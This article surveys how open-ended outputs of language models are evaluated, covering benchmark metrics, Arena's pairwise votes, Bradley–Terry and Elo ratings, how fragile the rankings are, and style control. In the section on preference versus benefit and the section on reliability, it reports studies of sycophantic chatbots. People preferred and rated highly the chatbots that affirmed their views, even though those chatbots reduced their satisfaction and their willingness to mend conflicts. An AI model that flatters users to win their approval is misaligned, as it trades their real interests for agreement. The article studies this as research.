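# Evaluating AI outputs that are better or worse rather than right or wrong

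## What it means for a response to be better without being correct

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot is a language model adapted for conversation, and a coding agent is one that can also read files, run commands and change software. Researchers build benchmarks to compare these systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent an ability. One of its examples is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ability is reasoning in several steps, the task is to answer the problem, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

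Scoring a response is easy when there is an answer key. 17 × 24 is 408, and any other answer is wrong, however well it is worded. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, and many different outputs would be acceptable but vary in quality. Examples include advising a worried patient about a headache that keeps coming back, cutting a long report to half a page, and refactoring code, which means rewriting working code so that it is easier to read and change but still does the same thing. Someone who knows the subject can often compare two attempts at one of these tasks and see that one is better.

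The difficulty of evaluation comes from the task, not the kind of software. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, compares free text with a spam filter. For the filter, once people agree on the labels and the metric, any two evaluators will compute the same accuracy from the same predictions. The same is true of a language model that answers multiple-choice questions.

Most benchmarks use tasks with answers that can be marked right or wrong. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part and 40.7% used nothing else, while 13.0% used human ratings. Users' requests are more often open-ended. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a language model classified short English queries that people had sent to GPT-4, labelling 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. The sample leaves out long messages and whole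 conversations, so this three-to-one ratio is rough.

### Why one right answer is missing

Often several answers are valid. Suppose two friends are planning an evening and one suggests a film. The other might refuse and ask for something more active, or might agree and mention a new film about Alan Turing. Researchers used to score free text by counting the words it shared with a reference text, using metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE. With the refusal as the reference, the acceptance gets a BLEU score of 0. This example comes from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), which found that these scores tracked human judgement weakly on Twitter conversations and not at all on technical chat, because good replies can have no words in common.

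Quality also has several dimensions, and improving one can worsen another. Raschka imagines a request for a three-bullet summary of a technical report. One summary is factually correct but omits the report's main limitation, another covers every result but uses five bullets, and a third is short and clear but gets one number wrong. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) divides the quality of a long answer into nine dimensions, including completeness, factuality and conciseness.

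The same trade-off appears between whole models. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts from 44 occupations ranked unlabelled work that people and models had produced for the same assignment. Among that year's models, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for appearance, such as the layout of slides, and GPT-5 for accuracy. Which of them is the better assistant depends partly on how much the client cares about appearance.

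Responses that meet the minimum standard can still differ in quality. Two refactorings may both pass every test, even though one leaves three copies of the same function and the other leaves one. On the seven-point scale in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), a pass mark of 5 would treat three different grades alike: 5 is "acceptable" despite noticeable rough edges, 6 is "good" and fully usable, and 7 is "excellent", with nothing a reader would object to.

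Finally, the best answer can depend on who is asking. Advice to put every spare pound towards a debt may suit a nurse on a steady salary but leave a casual worker unable to pay the rent. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested this with questions about health and money. Professionals wrote profiles of imaginary clients with different levels of vulnerability, and three chatbots answered the questions without seeing the profiles. A judge model (a language model that grades other models' outputs) then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the person in the profile. Ratings of the same answers fell from 5 to 3 when the judge model was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, but stayed at 5 or 6 for users at low risk. Kempermann and colleagues did not check these ratings against human experts, so the size of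 the drop is uncertain, but it appeared for all three chatbots and in both subjects. Including up to five facts about the user in the question did not fully close the gap between the two ratings.

### Better, more accurate, preferred, acceptable, useful

People use "better" loosely for several different things, which an invented example can help distinguish. An applicant shows a chatbot a cover letter and asks whether it is ready to send. A warm reply praises the confident tone, corrects the only spelling mistake and wishes the applicant luck. A blunt reply corrects the same mistake, wrongly says the 600-word letter has 700 words, and advises cutting the opening paragraph about the applicant's childhood because recruiters look for relevant work first.

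The warm reply is more accurate, since everything in it is true, and the applicant probably prefers it. Both replies are acceptable, since either leaves the applicant with a clean letter and does no harm. But the blunt reply is more useful in the long run, because the applicant's next ten letters will open with relevant work. With only two replies, some of these standards are bound to favor the same one, as accuracy and preference do here, but they are still separate. If the blunt reply's word count were corrected, the two would be equally accurate, and the applicant might still prefer the warm one. "Better" is an overall verdict that depends on which standards the judge counts and how heavily, so two people can agree on every fact about the replies and still disagree about which is better.

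*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experimental case of a gap between accuracy and usefulness. When three language models were given ten written medical scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who worked through the same scenarios with the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They did worse than a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Users also failed to pick out correct suggestions when they got them. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the size of the gap may have changed. The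 trial still shows that a model's accuracy on a complete description is a poor predictor of how much it will help a person.

People also do not always prefer the more accurate response. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

What people prefer can also differ from what benefits them in the long run. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal matter with three unlabelled chatbots: one that affirmed their views, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. The affirming chatbot was the one that 54.6% most wanted to continue with. In a separate three-week experiment, people assigned to the affirming chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social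 interactions than those assigned to the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small and the two experiments involved different people, but the preference result alone would not have led anyone to expect it.

### Which one, and by how much

A judgement is ordinal if it only ranks one response above another. It is cardinal if it also gives the size of the difference, on a scale where a gap of 10 points represents ten times the difference in quality that a gap of 1 point does.

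*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows why it matters how much better one response is than another. In its example, two models answer three prompts. Model B wins two of them through slightly better style, and each win is worth 0.2 on some scale of value. Model A wins the third by avoiding a critical medical error, which is worth 100. B has more wins, two to one, but A has more total value, 100 to 0.4. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training procedure that receives only ordinal comparisons can always find the model its developer would most prefer. The reason is that two developers can agree on the winner for every prompt but disagree on how much each win matters. Their records of wins are identical, so the procedure must return the same model to both, and that model can be wrong for one of them.

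Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often people prefer one response to another doesn't establish how much better it is. Nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling error to the same text with one, and nearly everyone will prefer sound health advice to dangerous advice, though more is at stake in the second choice. Their objection applies to the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links strength numbers to win rates, because it assumes that a response nearly everyone picks must be much better.

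One study measured how much better a response was by asking people how much they would pay to swap the worse response for the better one. Replacing a meaningless error string with a full answer about data structures was valued at 6.34, after adjusting for differences between raters. Replacing a decent explanation of "nuclear family" with a slightly fuller one was valued at 0.13. No money changed hands, which leaves some doubt about how seriously people took the amounts. Many datasets use a coarser measure, in which raters mark a response as "slightly", "moderately" or "significantly" better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats these labels as ordered steps. Nobody knows in advance how far apart the steps are, so a model has to learn the cut-off points between them from the data.

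Knowing that one response is better than another, or even by how much, does not show that it is good enough to use. If u(A) and u(B) are the quality of two responses and t is the minimum a user needs, a comparison depends on the difference u(A) − u(B), whereas fitness for use depends on whether u(A) reaches t. Subtracting ten points from both responses leaves the difference unchanged, but both may now fall below t. The same limit applies when people put a monetary value only on swapping one response for the other.

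LMArena, a public website where people compare anonymous replies side by side, lets users call a tie or reject both replies as not up to their standards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed votes from the site and found that 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Without the "both are bad" option, some of those rejected replies would have been recorded as winners.

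Losing is just as ambiguous, because every loss counts the same however bad the work was. Patwardhan and colleagues took work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human expert's and asked other experts how bad it was. The most common answer was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that a client could have used it. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

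### Forms of judgement

The vote on LMArena is a pairwise comparison. This method is appealing because the judge needs only two texts and no fixed standard, and Jahan and colleagues regard it as generally less demanding than giving a score. A pointwise score grades one response on its own, as the seven-point scale does. It can have a pass mark, provided that a 5 means the same thing from one day to the next. Pointwise scores are also less cardinal than they look, because a response that scores 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as one that scores 1.

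A rubric replaces the single grade with a written list of criteria, usually weighted. Some may be blockers, meaning that failing even one makes the whole output unacceptable. Raschka favours hard checks of this kind because an output with a false central claim can still earn a good average through style and coverage.

Some judgements come out of ordinary work. When a coding agent submits a pull request, a proposed change to a software project, a maintainer accepts or rejects it. That decision settles whether the change was good enough, but not by how much it passed or fell short. Users also give indirect evidence when they keep the code, ask again or give up, which an evaluator then has to interpret.

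Whichever form evaluators choose, they need to check it for reliability and validity. A method is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures the quality people meant to measure. An answer key makes reliable scoring easy, but validity still has to be shown, and only 53.4% of the benchmark papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues offered evidence of it. On open-ended tasks, both are in doubt. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that nobody can measure an ability directly, the way they can measure height. Tired participants and confusingly worded questions add different kinds of error. Repeating the measurement with fresh participants will average out the error from tiredness, but not the error from the confusing wording.

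A reliable method can also measure the wrong thing. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments of about 800 people each on advice about personal conflicts. In both, people rated replies that took the user's side about 9% higher in quality than replies that did not. Those replies also made them less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% when they imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and by 10% when they discussed one of their own. The ratings were consistent across the two experiments, but if good advice about a quarrel is advice that helps to mend it, they favored the worse replies.

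## How pairwise votes become a ranking

Scores out of ten are comparable only if voters use the scale in the same way, and a crowd of strangers does not. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for collecting votes instead of scores. Comparisons avoid much of the problem, because a voter who would score every reply two points lower than another voter would still pick the same winner. Preferences are also often simpler to collect than scores and more reliable, according to *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026). But a vote doesn't record how much better the winner was or whether either reply was good, so the ranking has to be based entirely on which model won each comparison.

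### A vote on Arena

The best-known pairwise votes come from Arena, formerly LMArena, which the research organisation LMSYS opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Suppose a visitor wants help writing to a landlord who has raised the rent. The visitor types the request, and the site sends it to two models and shows their replies side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". If neither is clearly better, the visitor can ask for a firmer letter and compare again. The visitor then votes for one letter, calls a tie or rejects both as bad.

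The models' names appear only after the vote. Votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and the site draws a new pair of models after every vote, even within the same chat. The company shares some of the feedback with model developers, according to Arena's *How It Works*. Arena bases its chat leaderboard, but not its agent leaderboard, on these blind votes.

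By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models. Ranking those models by their number of wins would have been unfair because they faced different opponents. Chiang and colleagues showed closely matched models together more often because they were least sure about those comparisons. A strong model that mostly meets other strong models may win only half its votes, a smaller share than a mediocre model that mostly meets weak ones.

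### The Bradley–Terry model

In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a way to account for opponents' strength. Their method gives each model i a positive strength s_i and assumes that model i beats model j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). A model of strength 3 beats a model of strength 1 three times in four. The odds of winning, meaning wins divided by losses, are s_i / s_j.

Leaderboards usually turn strengths into ratings by taking the logarithm to base 10, multiplying by 400 and adding a constant. A ratio of strengths becomes a difference of ratings, R_i − R_j, and the win probability becomes

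P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

With a 100-point lead, the odds are 10^(100/400), or about 1.78 to 1, so the higher-rated model should win 1.78/2.78 of the votes, or about 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 gives 91%. The 400 is a convention from chess. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic".

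Because odds are ratios of strengths, you can multiply them to compare A with C through B. If A beats B in 60% of votes, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If B also beats C in 60% of votes, the odds of A beating C should be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is a win rate of 2.25/3.25, or about 69%. A's rating is 70 points above B's, and B's is 70 points above C's.

Real votes sometimes follow this rule closely. In the data from Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo beat an earlier GPT-4 in 68% of the votes between them, and the earlier GPT-4 beat the small model Mistral 7B in 80%. Multiplying the odds gives GPT-4 Turbo a predicted win rate of 89% against Mistral 7B, and its actual rate was 90%.

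### Fitting the ratings

An evaluator has to estimate the strengths from the votes, usually by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. To find these ratings, the evaluator takes the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to each vote's observed outcome, adds these up over all votes, and maximizes the total.

At that maximum, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A computer can find these ratings by starting with equal ones, raising the rating of any model that has won more than predicted, lowering the rating of any that has won less, and repeating until the two numbers agree. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks models on data analysis from users' pairwise choices, uses standard iterative algorithms of this kind.

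The fit always produces a ranking, even when no set of strengths can reproduce the votes. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, as before, but A beats C in only 45%. With 100 votes on each pair, A has 105 wins, B has 100 and C has 95. The best fit puts A about 12 points above B and B about 12 points above C, instead of 70. It also gets every pair wrong:

| Pair | Observed | Fitted, 100 votes per pair | Fitted, 1,000 votes on A against C |
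|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 51.7% | 48.1% |
| B beats C | 60% | 51.7% | 48.1% |
| A beats C | 45% | 53.3% | 46.2% |
| Ranking | none fits | A, B, C | C, B, A |

In the last column, the win rates are the same, but the site has shown A against C ten times as often, which reverses the ranking. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that if preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, different ways of choosing pairs can produce different rankings, however many votes there are. Chiang and colleagues corrected for uneven pairing by dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the site would show that pair. Every pair then counts equally, and the ranking in the example returns to A, B, C. The fitted percentages are still wrong, because one number per model cannot describe a cycle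 of preferences.

Ties need their own rule because the basic formula allows only wins and losses. Arena has counted a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model, so a model with 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties is treated as having won 55 votes out of 100, or 55%. Discarding the ties instead would give the same model 40 wins out of 70, or 57%.

Each rating also needs a confidence interval, a range that accounts for chance in which votes were collected. One method, the bootstrap, draws a new set of votes at random from the old ones, allowing repeats, and refits the ratings. Doing this many times shows how much the ratings vary. Chiang and colleagues instead chose a formula called the sandwich estimator because it gave narrower intervals in large samples. It works even if the votes do not follow the Bradley–Terry curve, but the interval is then around the best-fitting rating, which may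 still fit the votes poorly.

Small leads take many votes to establish. A 10-point lead means the higher-rated model wins 51.4% of the time. It would take about 4,600 votes, not counting ties, to distinguish that from 50% with 95% confidence if the two models were compared only with each other.

### How Elo differs

Arena's early leaderboard used Elo ratings, as its launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), explains. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and its formula for the probability of winning is the same. The difference is in how the ratings get their values. Elo changes them after each game:

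new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted probability of winning),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. With K at 20, a model with a 100-point lead gains 7.2 points if it wins and drops 12.8 if it loses. Its opponent moves by the same amount in the other direction.

Updating ratings after each result suits chess, because players improve and decline and a recent game is better evidence than an old one. But it also makes the ratings depend on the order of the votes. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that such ratings can usefully follow a changing pool but never settle on fixed values. A fixed version of a language model does not improve with practice, so an old vote is about as informative as a new one, provided that voters and prompts stay similar. Arena switched to fitting all the votes together with Bradley–Terry, which Chiang and colleagues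 considered better for statistical estimation.

### What the ratings assume

The Bradley–Terry model gives each model a single strength for all prompts. *VARCO Arena* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption explicitly because its method depends on it. The method runs a knockout tournament between models on each prompt and pools the results as though the prompts were interchangeable. With 20 models, this takes 19 comparisons per prompt instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

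The assumption fails if models are good at different things. Suppose one model wins 70% of votes against a rival on code but only 40% on letters. If half the prompts are about code, it wins 55% overall and ranks higher. If only a fifth are, it wins 46% and ranks lower, though neither model has changed. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) therefore considers the language, type of task and date of each Arena vote as well as the winner.

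The standard fit also treats votes as independent. Fifty votes from one person with firm views about bullet points provide less information than fifty votes from fifty people, so an interval calculated without accounting for who voted is too narrow. In the early Arena data, each person cast 2.7 votes on average, which limits the problem, but a few people may still have voted many times.

Finally, the prompts and voters have to resemble the prompts and users that the leaderboard's reader has in mind. In the data Chiang and colleagues described, 77% of conversations were in English, and the average conversation had 1.3 turns. The main topics included poetry and film recommendations. Those votes may be good evidence about casual chat, but they are weak evidence for an insurer choosing a model to handle long claims in Portuguese. More votes from the same crowd would narrow the intervals but would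 not make the ranking more relevant to the insurer.

Some problems come from outside the formula. Voters may respond to style, so Arena tries to adjust for it by adding features of the replies to the fit. Developers may also test several versions privately before listing one, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented.

### A rating has no zero point

Adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change the ranking or any predicted win rate, so a leaderboard has to fix the scale by choosing a reference point. Arena at one time did this by setting the rating of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, at 1,114.

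A rating of 1,300 means that a model should win a certain share of votes against the others in the pool. It doesn't show that the model is good enough for any particular use.

Even with a "both are bad" button, an ordinary fit to the votes gives no standard for whether a reply is acceptable. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) treated "both are bad" votes in Arena data as ties, so two useless replies counted the same as two excellent ones. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* excluded these votes. Either choice is reasonable for ranking, but both discard the only direct evidence that a reply was not good enough.

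Voters' standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* could study this because many models on the site are fixed versions that people judged over many months. If voters become stricter with both replies to the same degree, they will press "both are bad" more often, but the win rates may not change.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that they had to remove only two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) in a public Arena dataset to change which model ranked first. GPT-4-1106-preview moved from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

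Trying every possible pair of votes would have meant refitting the ratings about 1.65 billion times. Huang and colleagues used a shortcut:

1. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and started with the closest pair of models on either side of the cut-off, such as first and second place.
2. They used calculus to estimate how much the gap between those two models would change if each vote counted slightly less.
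3. They removed the votes with the largest estimated effect in the direction that would close the gap.
4. They refitted the model without those votes and checked whether the order had really changed.

The last step makes every reported reversal exact. The shortcut can miss others, so a leaderboard that passes the test may still be fragile.

A vote pulls on the ratings in proportion to how far the result was from the prediction, so upsets have the most influence. Both of the removed votes were upsets. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to Vicuna-13B, which ranked 43rd, and to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th. A judge model, GPT-5.1, rated both votes as atypical of what users would prefer. Even if that rating is right, an unusual preference isn't necessarily a mistake, and the study does not show that Arena should delete such votes.

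Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other platforms and, for comparison, on two sports:

| Data | Judge | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
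| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | match results | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench was the most robust of the language-model rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges may be the reasons. But it also compares only six models, and a large lead is harder to overturn, so the result does not prove that experts produce more robust rankings. Rankings from language-model judges were not consistently more or less robust than those from human judges.

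The 0.003% figure describes the worst possible choice of votes to lose, and losing votes at random has a much milder effect. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Arena votes at random, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, the top model stayed first in all 100. The two GPT-4 versions were close to begin with, so they are best treated as practically tied. The broad order of the leaderboard can still be sound, because losing two votes would not erase a clear gap between first place and fortieth.

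### Reading close ranks as ties

On 14 November 2025 LMArena announced that it would show each model's raw rank and a "rank spread", the range from the best to the worst position the model could plausibly hold. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. If two spreads overlap, LMArena treats the models as tied. The site had previously shown only the best rank, which favored new models because a model with few votes has a wide interval, so few others lie clearly above it.

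Neuhof and Benjamini applied a stricter version to about 140,000 Arena votes from 2025, keeping the 45 models with more than 2,000 comparisons each. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clear leader, with a rating of 1,126. OpenAI's o3 came second with 1,083, but its true rank could have been anywhere from second to seventh. The next five models could each have been anywhere from second to seventh or eighth. On the 400-point scale, the 13-point gap between second and seventh place means the second-place model would win 52% of votes against the seventh. Gemini 2.5 Pro would win about 56% against o3.

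The stricter version demands stronger evidence for each comparison, because a ranking of 45 models involves 990 pairs and some will look different by chance. About half the models got the same range of ranks as under Arena's rule, and most of the others got a wider one. The usual error bars are least dependable when models are closely matched, which is when readers most want to know which is ahead. In simulations where some models were truly equal, ranges from a simple bootstrap contained the true rank only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the stricter method.

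Specialised leaderboards have fewer votes, so their rankings are less certain. Sargent and colleagues found that the model in first place on Arena's mathematics ranking in October 2026 could have ranked anywhere from 1 to 29. Someone choosing between the top few models on that list would do better to consider price, speed or a trial on their own work. Such results can also be presented by grouping models into tiers. Ameli and colleagues make this possible in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* by modelling how the competitors' performances vary together.

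### Better estimators

LMArena has published the code behind its leaderboards, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) commits the company to releasing part of its data. Statisticians have used the code and data to propose improvements, several of them in 2026.

Some proposals no longer give each model a single strength. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) lets the ranking change with the prompt and marks each pair of models as unresolved if the interval for their difference includes zero, and as resolved otherwise. Splitting the votes by task, however, leaves few for each. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) deals with this by assuming that performance across tasks follows a small number of patterns, so that votes on one task help to estimate another. It then confirms that a model is in the top group, rules it out or leaves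 the question open. These methods give users more relevant rankings and show where there are too few votes to decide, but using votes from other tasks helps only if the assumed patterns are real.

Frauen and colleagues go further and do without the Bradley–Terry curve. In their framework, the evaluator chooses what a score should mean, then estimates it from the win probabilities. One option is the Borda score, a model's average chance of beating each of the others. In the earlier example with the 45% win rate, A scores 52.5%, B 50% and C 47.5%. These averages still put A first, but they don't imply that A should beat C. The framework also allows evaluators to estimate the probabilities with machine learning while keeping the confidence intervals valid, and includes a way to choose which votes to buy on a fixed budget. It doesn't determine which kind of score is best, and Frauen and colleagues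 accept that no ranking method is best in every respect.

Other proposals supplement scarce human votes with judge models, which are cheap but may be biased. Sargent and colleagues use the human votes to correct the judge. Suppose a judge model predicts that A would win 62% of 100,000 prompts on which nobody has voted. On 1,000 other prompts with human votes, it predicts 61%, but people chose A 57% of the time. The judge overestimates A's win rate by four points on those prompts, so the corrected estimate for the prompts without votes is 58%. The full method also adjusts for how often the site shows each pair and gives the judge less weight where its predictions are unhelpful.

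In large samples, this should be at least as precise overall as using the human votes alone. In experiments with simulated data, it cut the cost of evaluation by up to 53% without losing precision. The saving on a live site could be smaller, because it depends on how well the judge predicts that site's voters. Sargent and colleagues also prove that if a site's rate of sampling a pair falls toward zero, the site cannot estimate that pair's win rate with the usual precision, because people's preferences contain variation that no fixed judge can predict.

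A new model is harder to rank because it has no human votes. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) places it among older models by combining judge models' verdicts with the older models' human votes. The test used 20 Arena models and 32,980 prompts, treating each model in turn as new. The method's 95% intervals contained the rating from human votes for 14 of the 20 models, when 19 would be expected. Part of the shortfall may come from uncertainty in the human ratings, which the intervals left out. Still, such a placement is best treated as provisional until people have voted on the model.

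With several judge models and no human votes, an evaluator also has to decide how much to trust each judge. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry formula. This number multiplies the difference in strength between two models, so a judge whose number is near zero is treated as voting nearly at random and has little effect on the ranking. On older Arena data, this raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.970 to 0.996 and made the intervals 5.4% narrower. On a new dataset of 45 models, the intervals were 13.5% narrower.

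In their simulations, treating unequal judges as equal made the intervals less trustworthy as comparisons accumulated, because the intervals shrank around a biased answer. The new formula fixes this when judges differ only in how sharply they distinguish good from bad. It cannot detect a preference that all the judges share, such as a liking for long answers, because it estimates each judge's reliability from the same verdicts it uses to rank the models.

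## Whether the preferred response is the better one

Ranking methods can summarise votes accurately, but they do not show whether the voters chose well. Treating a preference leaderboard as a measure of quality means inferring that one model is better than another because people prefer its replies. This assumes that voters notice what matters in a reply, that its appearance does not sway them, and that the replies they compare are a fair sample of what each model produces.

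All three can fail in ordinary use. The tenant who asked for a letter to a landlord can see which draft is firmer and better laid out, but probably can't see that the firmer draft cites the wrong notice period. If that draft came from a version of the model that nobody else can use, the tenant's vote is poor evidence about the version other tenants will get.

### What voters notice

Arena's voters wrote the request themselves, so they are better placed than outside graders to judge whether a reply fits what they wanted. They are less well placed to judge its facts, because people often ask about things they don't know, and voters aren't paid for the time it takes to check an answer.

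In one experiment, crowd workers, experts and language models compared answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A judge can see that an answer is short or badly written without knowing the subject, but has to know the right date to notice a false one.

Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning reply made up something that Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge has a commercial interest in finding fault with unpaid votes, and the 52% is a disagreement between two sets of opinions, so it doesn't show that half the votes were wrong. It does suggest that people who check replies carefully often reach different verdicts from casual voters.

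### Style control

In August 2024 Chatbot Arena's organisers tried to explain why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high, and why Claude ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. They suspected that the rankings were affected by response length and markdown, the codes chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which adds these features to the Bradley–Terry fit almost as if they were extra competitors.

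Let β_A and β_B be the natural logarithms of the two models' strengths. The ordinary formula predicts a vote from β_A − β_B alone. Style control uses

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

Each z measures how much the two replies differ in one feature: length or the number of headings, bold passages or lists. Each γ is the weight of that feature in voters' choices. The fit estimates the strengths and weights together from the same votes.

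The differences are proportional. For length, LMSYS first calculated (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B), measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Replies of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then put all four features on a common scale so that their weights could be compared.

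Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong and one reply is one unit longer on the common scale, the longer reply should win 56% of the time (odds of e^0.249, or 1.28). If model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a lead of 70 points, and A's replies are always one unit longer, length accounts for 43 of those points, so style control would cut A's lead to 27.

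The correction moved some models a long way on the overall leaderboard:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three of these models had tied for sixth place, but with both corrections they ranked 4th, 11th and 18th. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first throughout. Claude 3 Opus rose further when LMSYS controlled for markdown than when it controlled for length, presumably because it used less markdown than other models. How far a model moves depends on its style as well as on the weights.

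Tone also affects which response people prefer. Arena later added emoji counts and a five-step tone scale, from very negative to very positive, and used a language model to classify each reply's tone. Very positive replies beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative. When Arena controlled for tone and emoji, Grok-3 fell in the rankings and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

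In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported two further effects in votes from a new source, one-to-one chats that the site had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters favored the reply on the left, which is a position bias, and replies from models made by the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena corrected for both effects by adding terms to the fit.

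### Whether good formatting is part of quality

A response is no better for being on the left, so subtracting the effect of its position doesn't remove any real difference in quality. But length and formatting can improve a response. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a longer answer may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out. Even a very negative tone can be appropriate. Very negative replies beat negative ones in 65% of Arena's votes, which Arena explains by saying that some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them and are disappointed by a mild answer.

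LMSYS accepted that length and quality may go together. When a model explains its reasoning, its answer may become both longer and better. The fit has a term for length but none for the quality of the explanation, so its estimate of the effect of length includes some of the effect of the explanation. Adjusting for length then takes points away from a model for explaining its reasoning thoroughly.

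The published weights contain a small example of this problem. The weight on lists was 0.111 when the formula controlled for markdown but not length, and it fell to 0.031 when the formula also controlled for length. Longer replies usually have more lists, so the first weight included part of the effect of length. Completeness, or anything else that correlates with length but has no term in the formula, can distort the weight on length in the same way.

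Formatting is part of quality when it helps the reader use the content, but not when it only makes the content look more competent. Ordinary votes can't separate these cases, because the formatting and the content change together. An experiment could separate them by giving some people a plain version of a reply and others a formatted version of it, then checking which group made fewer mistakes in following it. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown, though a trial that recorded only votes would measure how much formatting sways people without showing whether it helps them.

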